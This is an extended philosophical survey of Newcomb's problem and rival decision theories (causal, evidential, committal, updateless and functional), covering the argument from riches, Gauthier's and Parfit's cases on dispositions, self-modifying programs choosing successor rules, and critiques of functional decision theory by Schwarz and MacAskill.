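*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1978) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent learns what is in the opaque box before deciding whether to take the thousand as well. Later writers usually make both boxes transparent. If the agent sees a million in the first box, she can leave with $1,000,000 or $1,001,000. If she sees that it is empty, she can leave with nothing or $1,000. Under both CDT and EDT, she should take both boxes whatever she sees. The predictor foresees this, so people who follow either theory nearly always find the first box empty. People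 who would take only the first box, whatever they saw in it, nearly always find a million there.

If an agent is disposed to take one box when the first is full and both when it is empty, either prediction would come true, so the predictor could choose the cheaper one. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assumes that a predictor with this freedom is stingy and leaves the first box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000. To be rich, she must instead be ready to take only the empty box and leave behind $1,000 that she can see.

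An agent who follows EDT would rather not look inside the first box before she chooses. She will take both boxes if she looks and only one if she doesn't. Wells calculates in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that, with a predictor who is 90% reliable, her expected payoff is $799,000 higher if she doesn't look, so she would pay up to that much to avoid free information.

### The argument from riches

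One-boxers like to ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Wells sets out the argument behind the taunt as an inference to the best explanation:

1. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT end up richer on average than people who follow CDT.
2. The best explanation of this is that EDT gives rational advice there and CDT gives irrational advice.
3. So in Newcomb's problem, EDT gives rational advice and CDT does not.

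Both sides accept the first premise. A cruder version holds that an option is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return. Wells points out that EDT tells people to maximise exactly this expected return, so causal decision theorists don't have to accept that version.

Causal decision theorists usually reply that two-boxers are poor because there was no million for them to take when they chose. Lewis gives this reply in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), and quotes Gibbard and Harper's moral that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded".

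Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, disagrees with those who take this to mean that the predictor rewards people for being irrational. Greene argues that the predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, whether or not one-boxing is rational. Greene thinks that a causal decision theorist should accept that rational people sometimes end up worse off.

Lewis hoped at first that even one-boxers would have to accept the moral. He imagined a predictor who announces that he will leave a million for whichever choice is irrational according to EDT. But if the agent believes him, a million becomes likely given that choice, so EDT recommends it and the story contradicts itself. Someone who accepts EDT can never expect, when choosing, that the irrational choice will be the one with the large reward, so she can consistently keep treating the one-boxers' millions as evidence that they chose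 well. Lewis concluded that the two sides had reached a standoff.

Wells challenges this argument with a different game. An observer puts $1 million in the opaque box if he judges that the player has blue eyes, and nothing otherwise. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to one-box in this game and everyone else tends to two-box. The one-boxers will be much richer, but only because of their eyes, and each gives up $1,000 every time. Wells argues that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem goes by a brain scan, the property the scan detects plays the same role as blue eyes.

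He accepts that riches can be evidence of good choices. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. One player takes the box for free, while another pays $3,000 for it. On average, the first gains $1,000 a game and the second loses $2,000. This difference reflects how well they choose, because the coin gives both players the same opportunities.

The comparison with eye colour is good, but it won't persuade a committed one-boxer. A player knows the colour of her eyes, so her choice gives her no new evidence about the box, and even under EDT she should take both boxes. In Newcomb's problem she usually doesn't know what the scan showed, and her choice is her best evidence about it. Wells is right that the player can control the same things in both cases, but causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about whether control is what matters.

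### Turning the argument on evidential decision theory

Another answer to the taunt is that if wealth showed who was rational, EDT would be refuted too. When the boxes are transparent, people who follow EDT end up poor, and the people who get rich are those who would leave the $1,000 even if they saw that the other box was empty.

*No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) added a case in which people who follow CDT do better than people who follow EDT. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it.

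If she follows EDT, she bets on the Red Sox whether she hears that she will win or that she will lose, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. Someone who follows CDT ignores the announcement, which has no effect on the game, and always bets on the Yankees.

| | Hears "you will win" | Hears "you will lose" | Average per game | Expected over ten games |
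|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT: always Yankees | 90% of games, gains $1 | 10% of games, loses $2 | +$0.70 | +$7 |
| EDT: always Red Sox | 10% of games, gains $2 | 90% of games, loses $1 | −$0.70 | −$7 |

Meacham, who uses the ten-game version, adds that the predictor has to turn some people away. If someone would bet on the Red Sox after hearing that she will win and on the Yankees after hearing that she will lose, then neither prediction can be true when the Yankees are going to win. He also notes that an evidential decision theorist who could bind herself in advance would commit to betting on the Yankees. Under what he calls the Binding Principle, losses suffered only by agents who can't bind themselves don't count against a rule.

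Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, argue that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages over the wrong population of acts. The table illustrates the second objection. Among people who have just heard that they will win, those who bet on the Red Sox gain a dollar more than those who bet on the Yankees. Among people who have just heard that they will lose, the Red Sox bettors lose a dollar less. Red Sox bettors do worse overall only because they hear more often that they will lose.

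This is a reasonable defence of EDT, but causal decision theorists defend two-boxing in the same way. Among people with a full box, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more, and the same is true among people with an empty box. Two-boxers do worse overall only because they find the box empty more often. An evidential decision theorist who groups people by what they have heard needs some reason not to group them by what is in the box.

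Schwarz, in a blog post also called *Why ain'cha rich?*, argues that neither side has a reason that the other must accept. Comparing people's winnings is useful only if they faced the same choice, and the two sides disagree about when choices are the same. An evidential decision theorist such as Arif Ahmed requires the people compared to have the same information, while Schwarz, a two-boxer, requires everything relevant outside their control to be the same, including the contents of the box. He concludes that the argument from riches always begs the question in the debate between decision rules.

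In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow looks for a fairer comparison in a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe suggests that a choice is irrational if the person would have done better by choosing differently in the same long series of games. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, Erica would find a million dollars in 90% of her games and average $900,000, but she could have averaged $901,000 in those same games by taking both boxes. Chloe averages $101,000 in her own series, where one-boxing would have averaged $100,000, so only one-boxing is irrational by her test.

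Erica replies with a game in which a predictor hides $100 behind whichever of two doors it thinks the player won't choose, and is right 80% of the time. Someone who always picks the black door averages $20 but would have averaged $80 by picking the white door in the same games, and the reverse is true for someone who always picks white. Both choices are irrational by Chloe's test, yet the player has to make one of them, so Chloe has to revise the test.

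I find Schwarz's conclusion hard to avoid as far as acts are concerned.

But Schwarz himself says that anyone who could decide, before the prediction, whether to become a one-boxer should do so, and that everyone agrees about this. Someone deciding what to train herself to do can therefore treat the one-boxers' greater wealth as a reason to acquire their disposition, whether or not the act of one-boxing is rational.

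### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that an act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition, even if the person knows that the act itself will leave her worse off. He held that a disposition is rational if the person who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other. He wanted to show that it is rational to keep one's agreements.

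His argument is easiest to follow in a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs:

| | The other person cooperates | The other person defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $300 | $0 |
| She defects | $400 | $100 |

Each person gets $100 more by defecting, whatever the other does. A straightforward maximiser therefore always defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she takes to be constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else. If people can always tell each other's disposition, two constrained maximisers get $300 each, while the members of any other pair get $100 each. A constrained maximiser then never gets less than a straightforward one would, and she gets $200 more whenever she meets another constrained maximiser.

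People can't read each other perfectly, so suppose that half the population are constrained maximisers. Two of them recognise each other with probability p, and otherwise both defect. With probability q, a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for her own kind, cooperates, and gets nothing while the other gets $400. The average payoffs are

Constrained: ½ × (300p + 100(1 − p)) + ½ × 100(1 − q) = 100 + 100p − 50q

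Straightforward: ½ × (400q + 100(1 − q)) + ½ × 100 = 100 + 150q

Constrained maximisers earn more on average than straightforward maximisers when p is more than twice q. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, constrained maximisers average $180 and straightforward maximisers $130. If people are harder to read, so that p is 0.6 and q is 0.4, straightforward maximisers do better, averaging $160 while constrained maximisers average $140.

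Even when the disposition benefits her, a constrained maximiser who has correctly recognised her partner as another constrained maximiser could still make an extra $100 by defecting. Gauthier says that cooperating is rational anyway, because it comes from the best disposition to have. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh proposes instead that she change her preferences so that cooperating is the best way to satisfy them.

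### Parfit's coconut and the armed robber

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, agrees with Gauthier that it can be rational to acquire such a disposition. On the standard theory of self-interest, an act is rational if it is expected to be best for the agent. That theory already recommends acquiring the disposition, because acquiring it is an act with good effects. Parfit denies only that acting on the disposition must then be rational too.

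He tests Gauthier's view on threats. Two people live on a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One always carries out his threats, and uses a bomb to try to make the other his slave. The other protects himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. This works until the first man, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If an act is rational whenever it comes from a disposition the agent had good reason to acquire, the second man should refuse to hand over the coconut, even though he will die.

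Gauthier at first accepted this, but he later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit replied with a version of the story in which the disposition saved the man's life some years ago, so acquiring it did make his life go better. In this version, a rescue party has also just landed on the beach. On Gauthier's revised view, it is still rational for the man to die over a coconut.

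Gauthier could say that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it is still good for the agent. That deals with the coconut example, but it weakens his case for keeping agreements. Parfit points out that being trustworthy helps people while they are negotiating an agreement, but often no longer helps them when they have to keep it. Once the hitchhiker reaches town, for example, her disposition to pay can no longer benefit her, so on this version of the view she has no reason to act on it.

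Greene reports that Gauthier eventually settled on a different condition, that it is rational to follow a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if she had never committed to it. The hitchhiker meets this condition, because without the commitment she would still be in the desert. Carrying out a failed threat violates it, because the person who made the threat ends up worse off than if he had never made it. Greene objects that people who follow this condition can't make credible threats, so they do worse than they could in situations where threats would have worked.

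Parfit's other case comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees him take it. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber is likely to leave. Taking the drug is clearly rational. But while the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

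Gauthier answered that these acts are good for the man because they convince the robber that the man is immune to threats. But the robber already knows this, since he saw the man take the drug and knows what it does. The acts therefore do only harm, yet on Gauthier's view they are rational because they come from a disposition that was good for the man to have. Parfit finds this very hard to believe, and he seems right.

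Gauthier also argued, in writing about nuclear deterrence, that if a policy is rational, the actions necessary to it can't be irrational. Parfit replies that the policy needs only the disposition, and the acts are unwelcome side effects. This is convincing in the case of the manuscripts, since the robber would have left whether or not the man burned them, but less so in the case of the hitchhiker. If the stranger never makes mistakes in predicting, she can get to town only if she will in fact pay, and it is odd to call her payment a side effect when it is what he was predicting. Parfit could still say, correctly, that the payment doesn't cause her rescue, but then he is relying on the causal reading of "if" that one-boxers reject.

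### Envy and success

Chappell uses Parfit's cases against a view he finds in the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that a rational person should never end up envying someone else's mere choices. On this view, a two-boxer who envies a one-boxer has only herself to blame, because she could have made the same choice. Chappell replies that the two-boxer doesn't envy the choice. She would like to have had the one-boxer's disposition when the predictor looked, and then to surprise everyone by taking both boxes. He concludes that whether a disposition is desirable is a separate question from whether it is rational to act on it.

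One commenter objected that people in such examples only want others to believe they are irrational, and don't really want to be. That is true, but if others can read someone's mind, she can't make them believe she is irrational unless she is.

Greene defends the opposite view, though he doesn't rely on Gauthier's inference. He thinks philosophers should test decision theories the way pharmacologists test drugs, by varying one thing and holding everything else constant. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on what they vary. If they vary the act and keep the contents of the box fixed, two-boxing always does better by $1,000. If they vary the agent's decision theory and let the predictor respond to it, theories that recommend one-boxing do far better. Greene takes both to be causal experiments, so he thinks a person can favour one-boxing and still hold that causation is what matters.

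Greene treats the medical version of the problem, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, the same way. Changing a person's decision theory would not remove the lesion, so a theory on which she should give up smoking deprives her of some pleasure without protecting her from cancer. An agent who follows Greene's approach therefore one-boxes and smokes. His approach has the advantage of giving both verdicts for the same reason.

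If the predictor made his prediction before the agent was born, her decision theory can't have influenced it, and Greene says that we can learn nothing from such a case about how well her theory works. An awkward consequence is that the date of the prediction can matter a great deal, even if the agent faces the same boxes and the predictor is just as accurate.

Greene tests theories rather than acts because he thinks it would be strange if being rational held people back. He suggests that among people with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, those who do best should be the most rational. Parfit doesn't find it strange, because he says irrational thinking can bring rewards and any good theory should allow for this. So Greene's experiments show which theory it would be best to have, but someone who agrees with Parfit can accept all the results and still deny that they settle which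 acts are rational.

None of the theories Greene examines completely satisfies him. He mentions that functional decision theory might solve some of their problems. It tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever someone predicts that output.

### Rewards for a way of thinking

The inference from dispositions to acts looks weakest when someone rewards or punishes a way of thinking, regardless of what the agent does. Chappell imagines a demon that scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose rational capacities are above some minimum. People would be better off being less rational, but nobody would say that this makes muddled thinking rational. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which he offers excellent food to causal decision theorists, and rotten rat meat or stale bread to evidential ones. The causal decision theorists eat better, but that is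 no evidence that their theory is true.

Gauthier imagined a demon that rewards beliefs about rationality, and he agreed that the beliefs could be false. Parfit supposes that the demon rewards people for believing that no act is rational unless the agent is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. They would have an excellent reason to acquire this belief, but that reason would not be evidence that the belief was true.

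Greene excludes such cases from his experiments. He counts a case only if the agent's decision theory affects her rewards solely through what it leads her to do. If someone poisoned every patient who took a flu drug, he says, their deaths would not show that the drug was bad at treating flu. A commenter on Chappell's post argued similarly that the decision theories discussed there are meant for situations in which others care only about what people would do, not why.

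This restriction reflects a difference between the two cases. The stranger in the desert doesn't care whether the hitchhiker would pay out of habit, gratitude or a theory. Chappell's demon doesn't require her to do anything, so his case contains no act X for the inference to recommend. His example refutes the claim that any advantageous way of thinking is rational, but it leaves open whether paying the stranger is rational.

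The armed robber is a harder case because he does care about an act. He leaves because he predicts that the man won't open the safe. But the drug also makes the man burn his manuscripts, which the robber neither wanted nor took into account. A defender of the inference would have to limit it further, to the acts that other people are responding to. It would then be rational to leave the safe shut but not to burn the manuscripts.

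Even this narrower version faces the problem raised by the coconut case. The man with the bomb normally leaves his neighbour alone because he predicts that the neighbour will ignore threats, but if he does make a threat, ignoring it kills them both. The same problem arises for the agent who finds a transparent box empty because the predictor has made a rare mistake. Her disposition to take only that box was the best one to have, but acting on it now earns her nothing when she could have had $1,000. Anyone who thinks that the hitchhiker should pay because her disposition was a good one must either explain why this agent shouldn't take only the empty box or accept that she should.

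So the inference fails in its general form, and the hitchhiker's payment needs its own defence. One could argue that we should judge her act from before the stranger looked at her, when the outcome was still open, rather than from when she is in town and has yet to pay. That is a substantial claim about rational choice, and the benefits of her disposition don't establish it.

If the hitchhiker has time to prepare, she doesn't need the claim that the best disposition makes its acts rational. On both Parfit's theory and Gauthier's, she should become someone who pays. But on Parfit's theory she should also drop that disposition as soon as she reaches town, if she can, and a driver who foresees this will leave without her. So she needs a disposition that she won't be able or won't want to drop.

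The hitchhiker may find it hard to become disposed to pay if she thinks paying would be irrational. Parfit grants that people may struggle with this and may have to resort to drugs or hypnosis. Philosophers study a pure form of this difficulty in the toxin puzzle, where a person wins a prize merely for intending to drink something unpleasant. If the hitchhiker could believe Gauthier's theory, she could simply decide to pay, so she would have a good practical reason to believe it, whether or not it is true.

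## Changing the decision rule

Parfit's hitchhiker could solve her problem by changing her decision rule, without changing how much she values her life or her $1,000. People can do this only clumsily, but a program that edits its own code might do it easily. The program would have to use its old decision rule to choose the new one, so the new rule would depend on the old one.

### Rules that pick themselves

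The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a method for a series of decisions is itself a decision. Anyone with a sufficiently general decision rule can therefore use it to ask which rule to adopt. The rule is self-recommending if the answer is that same rule.

Meacham makes this precise using comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. A rule is self-recommending for an agent if the strategies it leads the agent to follow are among those to which the rule assigns the highest expected utility.

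Even a good rule will fail this test for some agents. Someone may know that a coin landed heads, but also that she will forget this before she can bet on it. She would do better with the strategy "always bet on heads" than with any rule that relies on her later beliefs. Someone who cares about other people's happiness, but expects to care only about money later, has reason to prefer a strategy that her later self would reject. An alcoholic who likes the atmosphere in her local bar would do best to go there and not drink, but she stays at home because she expects that she would drink. Because these problems come from the agents rather than the rule, Meacham considers only agents who believe that they will keep the same utilities, will almost certainly never depart from the rule, and will update by conditionalisation, which means adopting the probabilities they previously assigned conditional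 on what they have now learned.

EDT can fail the test even for these agents. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a case where the failure is easy to calculate. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter in exactly two cases: the house is sound and she will pay him $1,000 when she gets the letter, or the house has termites and she won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying would be excellent news because it would mean that the house is sound, so under EDT she pays.

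Suppose she could choose her rule before any letter arrived, and thought there was a 10% chance of termites. If her rule is to pay, she gets the letter whenever the house is sound, and loses $900 on average. If her rule is to refuse, she gets the letter only when she has termites, and it costs her nothing. Her rule doesn't affect the chance of termites, so an EDT agent choosing in advance would adopt a rule of refusing to pay.

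Meacham's case against CDT is called Satan's Apple. Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, speeding up so that he makes infinitely many offers in two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, which costs her 10. At each offer, Eve reasons that one more piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number, so she is better off taking it whatever she does about the others. She takes them all and ends up with −9. Taking the first hundred pieces and then stopping would have given her almost 1, and she can calculate this in advance by CDT's own method.

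Meacham calls self-recommendation a nice feature of a rule, and treats its absence as some reason to look for another rule. But self-recommendation can't be enough to make a rule good. Yudkowsky and Soares mention, for a different purpose, a rule that picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. An agent following this rule that had to choose between "adopt the alphabetical rule" and "adopt the causal rule" would keep the alphabetical rule.

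### Yesterday's predictor and tomorrow's

Suppose a program follows CDT and can rewrite itself once, today. It will then play Newcomb's problem twice, each time with the usual $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The predictor in the first game scanned the program yesterday and has already filled the box or left it empty. The predictor in the second game will scan the program tomorrow. Each predictor is right 99% of the time.

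Let q be the probability that yesterday's box contains the million. The program compares four rules it could install:

| Rule | Expected from first game | Expected from second game | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-box in both | $1,000,000q + $1,000 | $11,000 | $1,000,000q + $12,000 |
| One-box in the first only | $1,000,000q | $11,000 | $1,000,000q + $11,000 |
| One-box in the second only | $1,000,000q + $1,000 | $990,000 | $1,000,000q + $991,000 |
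| One-box in both | $1,000,000q | $990,000 | $1,000,000q + $990,000 |

The program does best by installing a rule that one-boxes only in the second game, whatever q is. Decision theorists sometimes call this successor rule "son of CDT".

Yesterday's predictor may well have foreseen today's rewrite, in which case installing one-boxing for both games would be strong evidence that yesterday's box is full. But nothing the program installs today can affect what is in that box. In choosing its new rule, the program faces Newcomb's problem again, and as a CDT agent it considers only what its choice can cause.

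A good predictor would also have foreseen this reasoning, so q should be about 0.01. The program can then expect about $1,001,000 from the two games, whereas a program that had always been a one-boxer could expect $1,980,000. The CDT program can accept both figures and wish it had been a one-boxer before the first scan, without finding any reason to one-box now.

The successor's choice depends on whether the predictor's information about it comes from before or after the rewrite. If tomorrow's predictor worked from yesterday's scan, the successor would two-box in that game too. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, it would defect against a copy of the program made yesterday but cooperate with an exact copy of itself made tomorrow.

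An EDT program would keep its rule, because it already one-boxes in both games. But if it had already looked into yesterday's box, it would rewrite itself to two-box in that game. And if it expected to see into tomorrow's box before choosing, it would bind itself to take only that box.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this kind of rewriting counts against CDT. They expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use, but an agent following CDT should stop using it for future problems as soon as it can, while still using it for problems already under way. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, think this inconsistency over time is rational.

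A causal decision theorist can defend the rewrite as an act with good effects, which is how Parfit defends taking the drug in Schelling's robbery. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't cover Satan's Apple, where nobody inspects Eve's mind and her own acts are enough to ruin her. The causal theorist needs a different reply there, perhaps that no real agent makes infinitely many choices in two minutes.

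The loss of the first million is separate from the question of whether CDT is self-recommending. If yesterday's game were the only one, the program would find no better rule to install, so CDT would be self-recommending, but the program would still probably find the box empty. Meacham makes a similar point with a predictor who forecasts the agent's choice before the agent is born. Even a causal decision theorist who can bind herself will two-box in that game and probably get only $1,000. Anyone who counts the first million against CDT is therefore relying on the argument that one-boxers are richer, which causal decision theorists already reject.

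### Rules that need no rewriting

An agent could one-box in both games if its rule told it to act as it would have wanted to bind itself to act. Meacham describes such a rule, which he calls committal decision theory. The agent ranks comprehensive strategies by its initial beliefs and utilities, and then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for its present situation:

EU(S) = Σ P₀(wᵢ if S) × U₀(wᵢ)

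Here S is a strategy, the w's are the ways the world might be, and P₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. The agent needs neither willpower nor an earlier commitment. But the "if" must be read either causally or evidentially, and on the causal reading the agent would still two-box if the predictor had made her forecast before the agent existed. Meacham admits that under committal decision theory the alcoholic should go to the bar, because going there and not drinking is the best strategy, even though she believes she will drink.

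Researchers outside academic philosophy have developed a family of similar rules. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* calls them logical decision theories and says they share the principle of choosing as if one controlled the logical output of one's own decision algorithm. Timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out in 2010, takes an ordinary causal diagram and adds nodes for logical facts, such as what the agent's algorithm will output. The agent then considers what would follow from changing that output, whereas a CDT agent considers what would follow from changing its physical act.

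Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses a policy, a plan that assigns an act to everything it might observe. The agent evaluates the policy from the standpoint it had before it observed anything. In a standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, he asks the agent for $100. On heads, he gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid on tails.

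If the coin has landed tails, an agent who follows CDT or EDT keeps her $100, because she knows she won't get the prize. But before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays. A CDT agent would also rewrite itself to pay, but only if it could do so before the toss.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares presented FDT as a successor to these ideas. In Arbital's version, the agent chooses whole policies, which makes FDT updateless. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer that version, but their paper uses a simpler one in which the agent chooses single acts.

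They write all three decision rules in the same form. The agent picks the option a that gives the highest value of

EDT: E(U | act = a)

CDT: E(U | do(act = a))

FDT: E(U | do(output = a))

where E(U | …) is expected utility and "do" means setting one part of the diagram by hand and recalculating only what depends on it. "Output" is what the agent's decision procedure returns, given its beliefs and what it has observed.

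In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, an FDT agent proceeds as follows.

1. She draws a diagram with arrows from her procedure's output to her act and to the prediction, because the predictor bases his forecast on a model of how she decides. The prediction determines what is in the box, and the box and her act together determine her payoff.
2. She sets the output to "one box". The box is then full with probability 0.99, so this is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
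3. She sets the output to "two boxes". The box is then full with probability 0.01, so this is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.
4. She compares the two values, and takes one box.

By now she is almost certain that the box is full, so she may wonder why she shouldn't take the $1,000 as well. Going back to step 3, she sees that she could two-box only if her procedure gave a different output, which the predictor would probably have forecast.

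She doesn't believe her choice sends a signal into the past. Yudkowsky and Soares compare her and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, but it makes little sense to imagine one correctly giving a different answer while the other still gives 7336. They call this subjunctive dependence, and count causal dependence as a special case of it. A mere correlation doesn't qualify. If both calculators happen to be pink, painting one green would leave the other pink. For the same reason, an FDT agent smokes in the medical version of Newcomb's problem, since the lesion doesn't result from modelling how she decides.

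The hitchhiker can use the same method after she has reached town. She asks what her procedure should output there, knowing that the stranger based his decision on a forecast of that output. If he is right 99% of the time, paying is worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 and not paying is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. So she pays, although she never bound herself to. In the two-game example, an FDT program would one-box against both predictors and have no reason to rewrite itself, provided that each predictor had modelled its procedure.

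Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave as though one had done so. Parfit would reject this, because he distinguishes the benefits of a disposition from the reasons for acting on it. But Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that binding takes foresight and can take a lot of resources. An agent that expects to face many predictors but can't anticipate them all therefore has a practical reason to install a general rule for the future, to act as though it had bound itself wherever binding would have been rational, even if it agrees with Parfit.

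### The blackmailer and the bomb

Schwarz refereed the paper on FDT for a philosophy journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one example, he imagines someone who can prevent her ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and she will never face a similar situation again. Under FDT, she should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant, since she is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

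How accurately the blackmailer must predict for refusing to be the better policy depends on the stakes. Suppose that he demands $1, that ruin would cost her $1,000,000, that he threatens only people he expects to pay, and that he is wrong about a fraction e of both those who would pay and those who would refuse. Someone who would refuse loses $1,000,000e on average, while someone who would pay loses slightly less than $1. Refusing is the better policy only if e is below about one in a million, so an FDT agent accepts ruin to save a dollar only when people who would refuse are almost never threatened. If he makes mistakes more often than that, she pays.

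A reader of Schwarz's post argued that this rarity vindicates FDT, because the bad case is impossible if the blackmailer is perfect and too rare to matter if he is very good. Schwarz agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average. But he thinks a better test is how agents do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they came to face them. By that test, CDT agents generally do better. If he were designing an agent for our world, he would have it follow CDT and change its goal to include some concern for others.

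The philosopher William MacAskill's example, Bomb, is more extreme. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her, planning to put the bomb in the left box if the simulation chose the right one, and left a note saying that it did. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. Nobody else is alive, so her choice can't impress anyone.

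Under FDT, she should take the left box. If her procedure outputs "left", the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and put no bomb in it, so she saves $100. Choosing "right" would be better only if she would pay more than about $10²⁶ to avoid the fire. MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that FDT sometimes recommends an option that is certain to be worse than another. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* calls this the charge that FDT violates guaranteed payoffs, and disputes it.

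Defenders of FDT compare the agent to a gambler who takes an excellent bet and loses at odds of a trillion trillion to one. The comparison fits an agent that has bound itself, because neither it nor the gambler can back out. An agent that hasn't bound itself can still pay $100 and live. A CDT agent that expected this predictor to simulate it next week would bind itself to take the left box, because it would save $100 nearly every time, even though it would burn if the predictor erred. Both sides would therefore accept the risk in advance. They disagree about the agent that never bound itself, and in that case MacAskill's objection is hard to answer.

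In another of Schwarz's examples, a man could not have helped himself by binding himself earlier. He knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, so under FDT he should have them.

The son's existence is like a full transparent box, and his future misery is like the $1,000 he has to leave behind. But his father didn't predict or respond to what he would do. The hitchhiker would have bound herself to pay if she could, whereas a CDT agent in the son's position would never have wanted to bind himself to have children.

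The reader replied that the story is contradictory if every generation is certain to follow FDT, because the reasoning would have to go back forever. Schwarz answered that the story needs only a significant probability that the father's choice would have been different. He could not see even a statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

### What counts as running the procedure

An FDT agent has to know which predictions depend on its procedure. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) explains that one function can have many physical instances, and that an FDT agent imagines its output changing in all of them together. The dependence is clear enough if the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, but most ways of predicting people don't use anything like a copy.

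For instance, a predictor might notice that people from one country nearly always one-box, and look only at the agent's passport. Her decision procedure doesn't affect the forecast, so under FDT she should take both boxes even if the predictor is right 99% of the time. MacAskill objects that FDT therefore fails to recommend one-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though justifying one-boxing was one of its main motivations. A defender can reply that one-boxing is as pointless here as in Wells's game with eye colour. That seems right, but one-boxers end up richer in both games, so a defender who gives this reply can't also argue that one-boxing is rational simply because one-boxers get rich.

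MacAskill also finds it implausible that a very small change in how the predictor works could change what is rational. But any rule that maximises something has thresholds. EDT, for example, switches from two-boxing to one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005. Suppose the agent thinks that, with probability s, the forecast matches whatever her procedure outputs, and that otherwise it is unrelated to her procedure. Under FDT, one-boxing gains her an expected s × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000, so she should one-box if s is greater than 0.001, which requires only a slight suspicion that the predictor is modelling how she decides.

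This answer assumes that there is a fact for her to be uncertain about, but MacAskill argues that there is no fact of the matter about whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm. If a calculator would go wrong with numbers above a million, but nobody has ever used it for anything so large, its results so far fit both ordinary addition and a function that differs from addition above a million. This hardly ever matters for calculators. But a predictor's model of an agent may be accurate about some of her choices and crude about others, and under FDT, what she should do can depend on whether the model counts as running her procedure.

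*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that one-boxing must be correct if we assume subjunctive dependence between the agent and the predictor. This doesn't answer MacAskill's last objection, which is about what would make that assumption true. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no account of how to discover such dependence by observation and experiment, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Their formula takes the diagram as given. Arbital concedes that timeless decision theory's diagrams may not be able to represent anything more complicated than one exact algorithm running in two places.

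An FDT agent weighing its options also has to imagine its procedure giving different outputs. A fixed procedure with fixed inputs can have only one output, so the agent has to suppose something mathematically false. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may be false, and that people are fairly good at thinking about how others predict them.

Schwarz objects that when mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept everything that follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT agents reasoned this way, they would conclude that two-boxing would leave the box both empty and full. It is also unclear what they should hold fixed. If FDT had a different output for Newcomb's problem, it might also have a different output for some unrelated problem, and the agent might then choose an act because of its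 benefits in that other problem.

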